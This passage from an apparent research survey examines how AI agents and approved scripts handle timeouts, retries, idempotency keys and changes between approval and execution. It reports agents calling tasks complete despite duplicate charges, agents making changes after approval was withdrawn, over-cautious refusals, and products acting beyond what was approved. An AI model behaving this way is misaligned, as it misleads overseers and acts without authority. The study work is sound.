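A script is a policy in this sense because its branches depend only on the replies it receives. The result therefore applies to a code-based plan, even though Li's experiments used agents that choose each call as they go. Checking more often or using a better model does not help. A policy that never sends a second request avoids a duplicate, but it leaves the task undone if the first request was lost.

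The script can get a final answer if the service guarantees that no request takes effect later than Δ after the timeout. It waits until t₀ + Δ + λ and then reads. In the timeline, a read at 1:35 would have found the charge. If the developer had guessed that 30 seconds after the timeout was enough, the script would have read at 1:00, found nothing and charged the customer twice. Li notes that few services document such a limit. If delays occasionally run to hours, any limit a developer picks will miss some requests.

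The proof also assumes that reads cannot show unfinished work. If the service reported which requests it was still processing, the script could tell the two worlds apart for requests that had reached the service, but not for requests still in the network.

### When one key is enough

Li's other proposition is about a service that carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. A client that keeps sending the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement gets the effect exactly once, whether the original request was lost, completed, late, partly completed or delivered twice.

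Every copy of the request carries the same key, including the original if it arrives late and any duplicates the network delivers, so at most one can have an effect. The client keeps sending until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one does. If a batch of three charges stopped after two, the retry makes only the third.

Real services meet these conditions only in part. The client needs an acknowledgement of success, but version 1 of Stripe's API can return the same saved error for as long as it keeps the idempotency key. Stripe tells clients to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened by retrieving the object, inspecting the request in the dashboard and using webhook events. If that fails, they should contact Stripe before repeating the operation.

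Expiry also brings back a weaker form of the delay problem. Suppose a service keeps keys for fifteen minutes and a request spends two hours in a queue. The client retries after one minute, and the service makes the charge and stores the key. When the original arrives, the key has expired, so the service treats it as a new request and charges again. The guarantee holds only if the service keeps keys for longer than any copy of a request can be delayed. Keeping keys for 24 hours meets this condition far more easily than keeping them for fifteen minutes, and the client doesn't have to wait.

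### When a retry is justified

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turn these ideas into a rule for a single decision. RetryBench is a test in which a language model learns that a tool call has timed out and chooses what to do next. The researchers then replay the choice in every hidden world that fits what the model saw. In their notation, a is the proposed retry, o is what the caller observed, c is the tool's contract, and W(o, c) is the set of worlds consistent with both:

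```
AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c)
                      or, for every w in W(o, c): Terminal(w) and EffectFree(w)
```

An idempotency key protects a retry if the key has not expired and the service honours it for the same operation and content. Without such a key, the caller must know before retrying that the original attempt has ended and that it had no effect. A search that returns "not found" establishes neither, because the original may still be running or the search results may be out of date. If the evidence is contradictory, so that no possible world fits it, the second condition is trivially true, so Liu and colleagues require the caller to reject the contradiction instead of retrying.

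For a timeout followed by "not found", the outcomes are:

| Action | Justified retry? | Original ended without effect | Original still running | Original succeeded, but the search missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Yes | 1 effect, task complete | 1 effect, task complete | 1 effect, task complete |
| Retry with a changed key | No | 1 effect, task complete | 2 effects | 2 effects |
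| Wait, or report the outcome as unresolved | Not a retry | 0 effects, unresolved | 1 effect, unresolved | 1 effect, unresolved |
| Stop and mark the task complete | Not a retry | 0 effects, wrongly marked complete | 1 effect, task complete | 1 effect, task complete |

Only a retry with the original key completes the task in all three worlds without a duplicate. A retry with a changed key also works when the original has failed permanently, but RetryBench still counts it as unsupported because the caller couldn't have known about the failure. Waiting might work better in practice than its entries show, because the test ends after one decision and the model cannot check again. Under the test's contract, keys last for 24 hours, but the simulator has no clock, so it does not test expired keys.

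The HTTP standard has a similar rule. As ApyHub paraphrases it, a client should not automatically retry a non-idempotent request unless it knows that repeating the request is safe or can detect that the original was never applied. RetryBench is stricter on the second condition, since it also requires that the original cannot take effect later. But its formula includes only keys, and it would rule out repeating a full refund that the service can make only once. The HTTP rule allows that retry, which seems right.

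RetryBench weights the three worlds equally to score decisions, not to estimate how often each occurs. Li's late commits are also simulated. If a real service almost never commits late, checking before retrying will nearly always work, and a company may reasonably accept the risk when little is at stake. For large payments, the lack of a documented limit on how late a commit can happen matters more.

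Neither condition holds for the last line of the refund script, which sends an email. Email often has no idempotency key, and LIMBO's simulated mail service accepts none. If the call times out, the script can send the email again and risk a duplicate, or not resend it and risk the customer receiving nothing. A second copy of "We have refunded your duplicate payment" might make the customer wonder whether there were two refunds, while no message will probably bring another complaint. The reviewer can choose between these options before the script runs, as long as the script states which one it will take.

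## Experiments on agents that do not know whether a call took effect

When the refund script's email call times out, the script does whatever its author wrote for that case. An agent that chooses each call as it goes has to decide what to do when the timeout happens, and in 2026 several researchers measured how well language models do this. They gave agents office tasks in simulated services, made some of the calls fail in misleading ways, and counted the charges, posts and emails that resulted. Nearly all of these experiments used agents that react to each reply, so the results do not apply directly to a script approved in advance.

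### The design of LIMBO

The largest of these experiments is LIMBO, by Li at Microsoft. Its six simulated services cover social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. An agent receives one of twelve kinds of task, such as announcing a release on two platforms or refunding a duplicate charge but not the original. Each task ends by asking for every action to happen exactly once. The agent can call the services, wait, or ask a simulated on-call operator, who looks up what really happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, the agent files a report with a status and a list of any operations it is unsure about.

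In most runs, one write goes wrong in one of twelve ways:

| What the agent sees | What happened to the request |
|---|---|
| Timeout | It never ran; it ran but the reply got lost; it runs 90 seconds after sending; or it runs between 40 seconds and 2 hours after sending |
| Error 500 | It never ran, or it ran anyway |
| Timeout on a batch | The first half ran |
| Success | It ran twice |
| Clear error (temporary outage, lasting outage, rate limit or renamed field) | It never ran |

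The pairing of identical errors with different outcomes follows Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), which compares timeouts that hide a successful call with timeouts that don't. Li reports that Sun tested five models on 81 software-engineering templates, and that the models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key.

LIMBO records every completed effect in a ledger that the agent cannot see. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice for a while. Li ran 25,930 episodes, each one attempt at one task, with nine models from five companies. Most episodes used a minimal program that passes calls between the model and the tools. Others used GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or OpenAI's Codex CLI, which are production harnesses, the software that companies put around a model to run it as an agent.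 The harness made little difference. Agents produced duplicates in 27 to 30 percent of faulted episodes with the production harnesses and in 26 percent with the minimal program.

### When checking works and when it comes too early

The results depend heavily on the fault. Li pooled six frontier models and compared them with two weaker ones, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. The ninth model, GPT-4.1, completed only part of the design.

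| Fault | Duplicates, frontier models | Duplicates, weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after the write | 0.5% | 18% |
| Error 500 after the write | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit (90 seconds) | 56% | 70–71% |
| Redelivery (one request delivered twice) | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models handled lost replies almost perfectly because they nearly always checked whether the call had taken effect before trying again. Agents also completed the task in 99 percent of episodes where the request had never run, which shows that they were not simply avoiding retries.

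The same habit failed with late commits. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 was announcing a software release when its post to LinkedIn timed out. The model listed the recent LinkedIn posts, posted the announcement again, checked the list again and later reported the task as complete. Ninety seconds after the first attempt, the original request went through and the announcement appeared twice. GPT-6 Astra met the same fault in the same task, asked the operator, and posted once. A request that is 90 seconds late takes effect well before the operator answers. Astra had the lowest late-commit rate of the nine models, 25 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 13 to 42 percent because there were so few kinds of task.

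All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the request still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a service whose reads lag behind its writes, and they waited for the length of the documented lag, starting from the error. But that lag doesn't limit how late a delayed write can finish.

Redelivery gave every model about the same result, since without an error to react to, a better model has nothing to be better at.

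Li also estimated each factor's share of the explained variation in duplicates. For faults that an immediate read-back can settle, such as a lost reply, the model accounted for 53 percent and the tool contract for 30 percent. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounted for 81 percent and the model for 8 percent. Li added this split between fault groups after registering the planned analysis. In the registered analysis, which pooled all these faults, the contract accounted for 36 percent, the model for 9 percent, and the type of fault for most of the rest.

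Frontier models duplicated writes more often when they could check whether the write had taken effect, contrary to the usual advice to provide such a check. They duplicated 13 percent of writes that they could not read back, 28 percent of those with an up-to-date read-back, and 31 percent of those with a lagging one. The models trusted a read-back when they had one, even if the request was still on its way. When they had none, they asked the operator in 87 percent of cases, so the 13 percent figure depends on an operator who always knows the answer.

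The agents gave little warning of duplicates in their own reports. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of these, and in 80 percent it also listed nothing as uncertain.

### The instruction to act exactly once

A real user might not ask for each action to happen exactly once, so Li reran part of the experiment on six models without that instruction. The duplicate rate after faults that a read-back can settle rose from 12 to 22 percent. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29 to 51 percent, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4 to 7 percent. The duplicate rate for late commits rose from 58 to 71 percent, and the rate for redelivery hardly changed. The 0.5 percent figure for lost replies therefore applies to frontier models given an explicit reminder.

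Such a reminder can also make models too cautious. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, gave two OpenAI models simulated tasks in which the first write had never happened. With the original wording, which included the phrase "exactly one", the models completed the task in only 39 of 576 episodes and left it undone in the rest. Retinraj then added a recovery procedure and explained that the phrase referred to the final effect, not the number of attempts, and the models completed all 576. In a separate test, they completed 276 of 288 episodes with the explanation alone, which suggests that they had treated the phrase as a limit on attempts. Li's agents had no such trouble with a similar phrase, so its effect seems to depend on the rest of the prompt.

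### Keys on every write

In LIMBO's standard contract, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key. Li made a version in which all eleven do, mentioned the new parameter in the tool descriptions, and changed nothing else. Agents attached a key in 98 percent of the episodes with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. Late-commit duplicates fell from 61 to 9 percent, and redelivery duplicates fell from 74 to 7 percent.

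The remaining duplicates occurred when agents omitted or changed the key. Agents retried a late commit with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. In 56 other retries, the first request had no key, and 68 percent of these retries produced a duplicate. In two more, the agent made a new key, for example by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both retries produced a duplicate.

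A key also does nothing if the service ignores it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve workflows in which the write succeeds but the reply gets lost. A fixed rule of repeating any failed call caused duplicates in 53 percent of trials. Attaching a key to every write lowered this only to 45 percent, because only three of the twelve workflows used a service that recognised keys. Those three had no duplicates.

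Li compared keys with waiting, in which the client software holds back a repeated request for a set time and then checks whether the original took effect. The table shows exactly-once success (the agent finished the task without a duplicate) and the average simulated time per episode.

| Policy | Original runs after 90 seconds | Original runs after 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39%, 2.9 minutes | 34%, 2.8 minutes |
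| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43%, 3.2 minutes | 42%, 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99%, 6.2 minutes | 67%, 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 91%, 0.9 minutes | 92%, 0.9 minutes |

When the delay is short and known, waiting works better than keys because it doesn't depend on the agent attaching one. With a 90-second delay, a two-minute wait is enough and also reaches 99 percent. When delays vary widely, a sixth of the tasks are unfinished or have a duplicate even with an hour's wait. The exact figures depend on the distribution of delays that Li chose, and real services may have shorter or longer tails.

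Li also gave some client software access to the true remote state, including requests still in transit. The software achieved 87 percent exactly-once success under the standard contract. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from redelivery of writes without a key, which no client can prevent.

### Retries inside the client library

Many client libraries automatically resend failed requests. Li imitated this with a layer that repeats a call up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a rate limit, waiting longer each time. The layer passes only the final reply to the model.

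Exactly-once success fell from 72 to 50 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 77 to 51 percent and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59 to 48, so the gap between the strong model and the weak one shrank from 18 points to 3. The strong model would have checked for the charge before repeating it, but the library charged the customer again before the model could check.

A more careful layer can also make some results worse. Li built a guard that attaches keys where the service accepts them, checks before each identical retry, and reports unknown outcomes to the model. Under the standard contract, it raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59 to 76 percent, but with GPT-6 Sol it increased late-commit duplicates from 50 to 71 percent. The model was told that the guard would check before any retry, and it then asked the operator in only 3 percent of those episodes, down from 12 percent. But neither the guard's check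 nor the model's own could detect a request still in transit.

### A wrapper that checks before it retries

The guard extends an earlier design by Mansoor and colleagues, a wrapper between the agent and its tools. After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper checks whether the full intended result is in place and repeats the call only if the result is missing. The check has to cover the details, because an invoice record can exist while its amount is still blank.

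The experiments tested one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, in 300 runs of two tasks: activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, where each call had a 35 percent chance of timing out after dispatch, the wrapper reduced duplicates from 72 to 20 percent on the customer task and from 76 to 20 percent on the invoice task. Successful completion of the customer task rose from 64 to 100 percent.

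The comparison favors the wrapper, however, because the researchers told the baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment therefore measures the harm of blind retries and gives little evidence of what the model would have done without those instructions. When Li tried a version of the wrapper with four newer models, exactly-once success changed by no more than three percentage points for any of them, probably because most of these models already check. *Verified Tool Calls* also describes the drop in duplicates as significant in every setting, but its p-values for the customer task at the low and medium fault levels are just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Each of those comparisons used 25 runs per method.

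In a separate run, a version that checked but never retried did slightly better than the full wrapper, with a success rate of 80 percent against 72 and a duplicate rate of 20 percent against 28. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that the check accounts for most of the benefit and that each retry is another chance for something to go wrong. A later paper, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026), sets a harder standard of comparison. It uses blind retry only as a lower control and calls for a baseline that combines checking, waiting and keys.

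### How wording changes a single decision

For RetryBench, Liu and colleagues collected 1,728 single decisions on four software tasks: starting an automated build, opening an issue, creating a release and posting a review comment.

In their first study, the prompt explained the tool contract in full, including that a retry with the original key was safe. The researchers then added one line showing a second key, which was invalid, and varied how they described it. GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions for each description:

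| Description of the invalid key | Retried with original key | Retried with invalid key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The word "recovery" may have made the invalid key look like the one to use. The warning in the last row led to no wrong retries, but nearly half the tasks were left unfinished, which a count of duplicates alone would not show. Three more phrasings of each kind gave similar results, with 27 safe retries out of 120 for "recovery key" wordings and 113 out of 120 for neutral ones. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, used the original key every time.

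The second study offered no key and gave little information about how reliable the lookup was. It varied only the order in which the prompt listed the actions. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first. The effect came mostly from the build and review-comment tasks. Liu and colleagues don't explain it or claim that either order is better.

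These findings are specific to the models and prompts tested. The researchers chose the phrasings by hand, turned off the models' reasoning, and used model names whose underlying versions can change. A single decision is also weak evidence of how a model would handle a whole task. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 calls, a model with the same name duplicated 65 percent of late commits, although the tasks and settings also differed.

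### What simulated faults leave open

All of these experiments use simulated services and deliberately injected faults. A 56 percent duplicate rate under late commits therefore means that duplicates occurred in 56 percent of the episodes in which the researcher caused a late commit. The experiments do not measure how often a payment company's requests arrive late, which a business would need to know to decide whether to worry. Li suspects that real services accept keys even less often than LIMBO's do, but did not survey them.

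The papers are also recent preprints, so other groups have had little time to repeat or criticise them. Li preregistered the main hypotheses but later added the experiments that put keys on every write, introduced waiting, or removed the "exactly once" sentence, and labels these exploratory. Li's proof about late commits is more reliable because it holds for any service with such delays, simulated or real.

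### What carries over to an approved script

A script checks an outcome only if someone has written the check into it. The closest comparison in LIMBO is a set of simple scripted agents that Li used to test the simulator. One always retried, one checked first, and one retried with the same key. The table below applies these rules, and a script that stops after a timeout, to the $120 charge on INV-8. Each entry is the number of charges the customer ends up with, assuming the script reacts within 90 seconds and the list of charges is up to date.

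| What the script does after a timeout | Request lost | Reply lost | Late commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and reports the charge as unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Charges again without a key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lists the charges, then charges again if it finds none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Charges again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row requires a service that honours the key. None of these branches runs under redelivery, so the first request has to include the key.

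A reviewer can read the chosen row from the code, which is an advantage over an agent whose next step depends on its prompt. IdempotencyBench (Gopnal Swamy, 2026) also used scripted agents. According to Li's summary, exactly-once behaviour came from the system that executes the calls, not from the prompt, and keys helped only if they stayed the same across retries. A script can keep a key the same by setting it once as a constant, which would remove the omitted and reworded keys that caused the remaining duplicates in Li's experiment.

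The agents' good record with lost replies carries over less well to scripts. They checked because they had just seen a timeout, whereas a model writing a script has to anticipate the timeout before any call is sent. Agents attached keys even before anything had failed, so it is reasonable to expect models to include them often in scripts when the documentation offers them, but none of these experiments measured how often scripts contain keys or checks. The documentation probably also matters more for a script. When Li removed the statements about lagging reads from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22 to 34 percent, even though those agents could still see each reply.

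A script can't ask an operator unless it contains a step that stops and alerts somebody. The alert also has to reach a person who can find out what happened, as LIMBO's operator always could. A script can also falsely report success if it sends a fixed message such as "We have refunded your duplicate payment" without checking that the refund went through. The reviewer can ask for that check to be added before the message.

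Retries inside a client library affect scripts and agents alike, because both send their requests through the library. With the settings Li used, the line `payments.refund(charge.id)` could send four requests, and a check on the next line would run only after the last of them. The script doesn't show this, so the reviewer has to look up the library's retry settings and either turn retries off for writes or ensure every attempt carries the same idempotency key, as Stripe's libraries can do for their own retries.

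## When facts change between approval and execution

Suppose a reviewer approves the refund script at 10:00 and the company's scheduler runs it at 14:00. At 10:00 the invoice has two charges of $120, with the older one first in the list, and the reviewer checks both facts. At 11:30 a colleague who doesn't know about the script refunds ch_2 by hand. At 13:00 the reviewer withdraws the approval. The script doesn't change, and the scheduler starts it on time.

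A fact can change after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. Security engineers call this interval the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. The classic cases come from operating systems. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a privileged program that checks whether a path leads to a permitted file and then opens whatever the path leads to. Between those two steps, an attacker can point the path at another file.

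The refund script runs four hours after approval. Once it starts, perhaps a tenth of a second passes between the line that lists the charges and the line that refunds them. An agent that chooses each call as it goes may spend several seconds reasoning between those two steps. Writing the plan as a script therefore shortens the gap between reading and acting, but reviewing it in advance adds a delay that can be thousands of times longer than the time saved.

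### Changes in the target, the authority and the name

The colleague's refund changes the target, the record the script will act on. If the service's list still includes refunded charges, the second refund of ch_2 fails and the script stops before sending the email. If the list leaves them out, the loop has nothing to refund, but the script still sends the email. No money is lost in either case, because a charge can't be fully refunded twice. But if the script were setting a spending limit or a delivery address, it would overwrite the colleague's change.

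The withdrawal changes whether the refund is authorized. The reviewer may have learned that the customer asked their bank to reverse the payment, so a refund could return the same $120 twice. The company's approval system records the withdrawal, but the payment service can't access that system. If ch_2 hasn't been refunded, the token still works and the refund goes through.

What a name refers to can change too. At 10:00, `charges[1:]` meant ch_2. If the $80 purchase, ch_3, joins the invoice at noon and the list leaves out refunded charges, the same expression means ch_3 at 14:00. Jiang and colleagues write Bind(a, s) for whatever an action a refers to when the state is s. In their definition, the gap becomes a vulnerability when the state changes and

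```
Bind(a, state at check) ≠ Bind(a, state at use)
```

Writing the ID ch_2 into the script fixes the name. The other two changes need a check at 14:00.

### How a conditional request works

A conditional request is a write that the service carries out only if a stated version or condition still holds. Fielding, who edited the IETF's 2014 specification of the mechanism, gives its purpose as preventing the "lost update" problem, in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work. With ch_2, it works like this:

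1. At 10:00, the program that prepares the review fetches ch_2. The service returns the charge with a version tag, say `v7`, in a header called `ETag`.
2. The tag goes into the script as a constant: `payments.refund("ch_2", amount=120, if_match="v7")`.
3. At 11:30, the colleague's refund changes the charge, and the service gives it the tag `v8`.
4. At 14:00, the script sends its refund request with the header `If-Match: "v7"`.
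5. The service compares the two tags. Because they differ, it replies with status 412, "Precondition Failed", and makes no change.

Some services require this. GIG Cymru's *concurrency control*, part of an interface standard for the Welsh health service, requires status 412 for a tag that doesn't match and status 428 for a request with no tag. MDN's *428 Precondition Required* shows the same two responses.

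The tag must come from the review. If the script fetched the tag at 14:00, it would receive `v8`, send `v8` back and pass the check. The check would then catch only changes made in the fraction of a second between the script's read and write. A constant tag from the review extends the check to all four hours between approval and execution, much as some infrastructure tools refuse to apply a saved plan that has gone stale.

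The usual advice about a 412 needs changing for the same reason. According to http.dev's *if match*, the client should fetch the record again, reapply its change to the current version and submit it with the new tag, since the old tag will fail every time. This suits a person editing a document, who can see what changed. An approved script that does this automatically would apply the change to a version no reviewer has seen, so it should normally stop and report the refusal.

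If the refund succeeds but the reply is lost, the charge moves to `v8`, and a retry with `v7` gets a 412. That error doesn't show whether the script's own request or a colleague's changed the charge. An idempotency key resolves this if the service looks up the key before it compares the tags.

Many services offer no conditional writes. API Evangelist's *Conditional Requests & Concurrency* counts 125 providers in its catalogue that declare the `ETag` header and 76 that declare `If-Match`. Providers that don't declare `If-Match` may ignore the condition. On the HTTP working group's mailing list, Strauss quotes another participant's view that clients cannot expect servers to follow the condition, because most servers and resources won't support the field. A service that ignores the condition performs the refund and returns an ordinary success message, so a reviewer who sees `if_match` in a script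 still has to check the service's documentation.

### Facts that a version tag leaves out

`If-Match` compares the version of only one record. If the payment service stores bank disputes separately from charges, the customer's dispute leaves ch_2 at `v7`, and the refund passes the check. WebDAV, an extension of HTTP for editing files on a server, has a broader condition that can cover several resources and their locks if the server implements it, according to a passage of the HTTP standard that Tarreau quotes on the same mailing list.

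A withdrawn approval is harder to detect because the approval is held in another system. A version check can therefore work correctly and still let through a refund that is no longer authorised. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) starts from this case and proposes commit-time authorization, a rule about what must be true at the moment a service makes a change.

The rule draws on five kinds of evidence. The paper uses support tickets, code releases and web accounts, but the refund shows the distinctions just as well:

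| Evidence | What it would establish for the refund |
|---|---|
| Grant | The reviewer's permission is still in force |
| Premise | The facts behind the permission still hold, such as ch_2 being at version 7 |
| Dependency | Any step that had to come first, such as a fraud check, has finished |
| Binding | The permission covers this exact effect, $120 from ch_2 |
| Path | The run that makes the request may still do so, and nobody has cancelled it |

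A company declares which of these a given change needs, but grant and binding are always required. If it forgets to declare the fraud check, the mechanism will not look for one.

### Why the evidence must belong together

All the required evidence has to come from one justification. Suppose a ticket has moved from version 7 to version 8. Approval 3 was given at version 7 and still stands. Approval 4 was given at version 8, but its owner has since withdrawn it. A program that checks each requirement separately finds a live grant in approval 3 and a claim about the current version in the evidence that accompanied approval 4. Both items are genuine and current, so the program allows the change, even though the only person who approved changing version 8 has withdrawn that approval.

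The difference lies in the order of "some" and "every":

```
Separate checks:   for every required kind of evidence, some justification supplies it
Commit-time rule:  some justification supplies every required kind of evidence
```

Under the commit-time rule, approval 3 fails because its premise is out of date, and approval 4 fails because the owner has revoked it. If the owner had left approval 4 in force, it would be sufficient on its own, even with approval 3 out of date. Similarly, if one manager withdraws permission for a refund, the refund can still go ahead if another manager has separately approved exactly the same refund on current facts.

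Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, checks the available justifications in order and selects a complete one. This early check can avoid a useless request, but the result may be out of date a moment later. The service that makes the change therefore has to repeat the check in the same indivisible step as the write. With a lock around both, a withdrawal that arrives in between has to wait until the write finishes. The paper includes machine-checked proofs that no change gets through without a complete justification, as long as every write goes through the checked route. The proofs don't cover whether the company's list of requirements was right.

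### Carrying an approval to another service

A payment service can't check an approval and issue the refund in one step if the approval is stored elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro addresses this with a reservation. Shortly before the write, the approval service checks the justification and issues a single-use permit that specifies the exact effect, the version of the record, an expiry time and a random identifier. The service that makes the change verifies the permit and uses it up in the same step as the write, so a second copy of the request fails.

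One test measured how this compares with simpler defences. A ticket stayed at version 7 throughout while the approval changed in a separate service. Five language models each prepared the request three times per combination of case and defence, 300 requests in all:

| Defence | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
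| `If-Match` on the ticket | Change made | Change made |
| Client rereads approval and ticket | Refused | Change made |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

Every defence also let through a request whose facts had not changed and one covered by a new approval. The results were the same whichever model prepared the request, because the action was already fixed by then. The test is therefore a good guide to how the defences would handle scripts, whose requests are fixed in the same way.

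A service can still use a reservation after the approver withdraws. If the reservation lasts for time τ and each clock is within ε of the true time, the service can use it up to τ + 2ε after it was issued. In one simulated case, a reservation ran from tick 10 to tick 12, the approver withdrew at tick 11, and the service still accepted the reservation at tick 12. A company that needs withdrawals to take effect immediately has to make reservations revocable or coordinate the two services at each write.

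The remote service also has to support reservations, and an outside payment company's probably won't. A business can put its own gateway in front, keep the payment token there and have the gateway check approvals just before it forwards each refund. This shortens the gap between the check and the refund from hours to the time one request takes, but doesn't eliminate it.

### What current approval features check

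Products that ask for a person's approval often check less before acting than the reviewer might assume. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, has middleware that pauses a tool call until somebody approves it, and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, can also ask for confirmation. Santos-Grueiro examined version 1.4.4 of the LangChain package and version 1.47.0 of the OpenHands development kit and found that neither rereads the approval policy or external state when the tool runs. LangChain matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in the list, and OpenHands executes every waiting action once the user confirms. OpenAI's kit for building agents does look up a decision at execution time and ties it to the call's arguments, but this covers only one of the five kinds of evidence.

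Santos-Grueiro also changed the approval or the ticket while LangChain was holding a call for approval. In 23 runs, LangChain carried out all 28 waiting writes, although none was still authorized. In matched runs with the extra checks, the software blocked all 28.

In another case, all five models put two writes to the same ticket into one message, and the approver agreed to both at version 7. The first write itself moved the ticket to version 8, so under the declared policy the second no longer had a valid approval. LangChain ran both every time. Scripts often cause the same problem, since a script that changes one record in three steps makes the version its reviewer saw out of date as soon as the first step succeeds.

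Published security advisories show that real products have taken actions their approvals didn't cover. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 fixed advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, nothing changed after the approval, but the product executed something broader or different, such as the same command with other arguments or on another machine. In the remaining five, the approval still applied after a script, search path, link, configuration entry or policy had changed. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, and the selection rules excluded many other kinds of fault, so the counts don't indicate how often approvals fail. They suggest that rechecking facts at execution would have missed most of these failures unless the check also compared the approved action with the one about to run.

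### Whether models notice a withdrawn approval

An alert agent might notice the change on its own. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks on simulated services, in which a LangGraph agent reads records, prepares a change and writes it. The system prompt allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. When the first preparation or write returned, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the facts behind it. In different runs, the agent received no signal, received a plain notice with the reply, or had access throughout to a tool that reports the current status. The table shows the number of runs, out of 36 unless stated otherwise, in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change.

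| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused many requests as possible cyber misuse, so its results are hard to compare with the others.

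With no signal, the models could not have detected most of the changes, so the results in the first column partly reflect the test's design. But in 14 of the 36 cases, the agent's ordinary tools would have revealed the change, and the models still completed the task without authority in 8 (GPT) to 13 (Gemma) of these. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered. The notice worked for the three stronger models. The status tool helped mainly GPT, because the others seldom used it at the right time.

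Qwen's 15 failures after a notice are the closest match to how a script behaves. In 12 of them, the model had sent the write together with the preparation, so the notice arrived too late to affect the write. A notice also wouldn't help a script that has no code to read it.

Explicitly warning the model that its evidence is stale isn't a dependable safeguard either. In a separate study of 54 artificial tasks, models had to commit or abort changes, some of which were flagged with such a warning. Qwen committed 207 of 215 flagged changes. GPT committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 unflagged changes.

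Ordinary benchmarks can fail to detect this problem. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and withdrew the customer's permission just before the first change to the database. Without a check at the write, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorised change in all 12 of their runs, and Qwen made one such change. The official scorer gave full credit every time because it compares only the final database, which is the same with or without permission. No model that saw the withdrawal in a status query made the change. A company that tests its scripts by comparing databases would also miss such unauthorised changes.

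The drawback of refusing the write is that somebody then has to decide what to do next. In a trial with two coding tasks, OpenHands agents tried to publish to a production site after the approval was no longer valid, and the release service rejected the request. The instructions allowed a separately approved test site as a fallback. The agents, which ran on GPT, Fable and Sonnet, published to the test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. A script could do the same only if the fallback were written into its code.

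### How common the openings are

Few researchers have directly studied this gap in AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only two papers on it.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduced TOCTOU-Bench, which draws on 97 simulated office tasks in banking, messaging, travel and file management. Lilienthal and Hong kept the 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls and did not involve planted instructions. They checked these by hand and found 56 in which an early call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. By that standard, most plans with two or more calls have a gap, including the refund script.

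The researchers tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky plans reduced their number from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools, such as a lookup followed by a payment, found 25 percent of the marked cases in the reference plans and 14 percent in the model's own plans. Merging the two tools into one worked much better, and in the messaging tasks it cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. A script gets most of this benefit without merging tools, because no model has to run between its lines.

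With all three defences together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent. The 12 percent seems low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were risky. It may count only what the monitor detected, since a monitor that finds 14 percent of 55 risky plans would flag about 12 percent of the 66 tasks. The labels also mark places where a change could matter, and Lilienthal and Hong report no runs in which a record changed. Their monitor saw only tool descriptions. A reviewer with a script has more information, because the code shows that the refund uses the result of the lookup.

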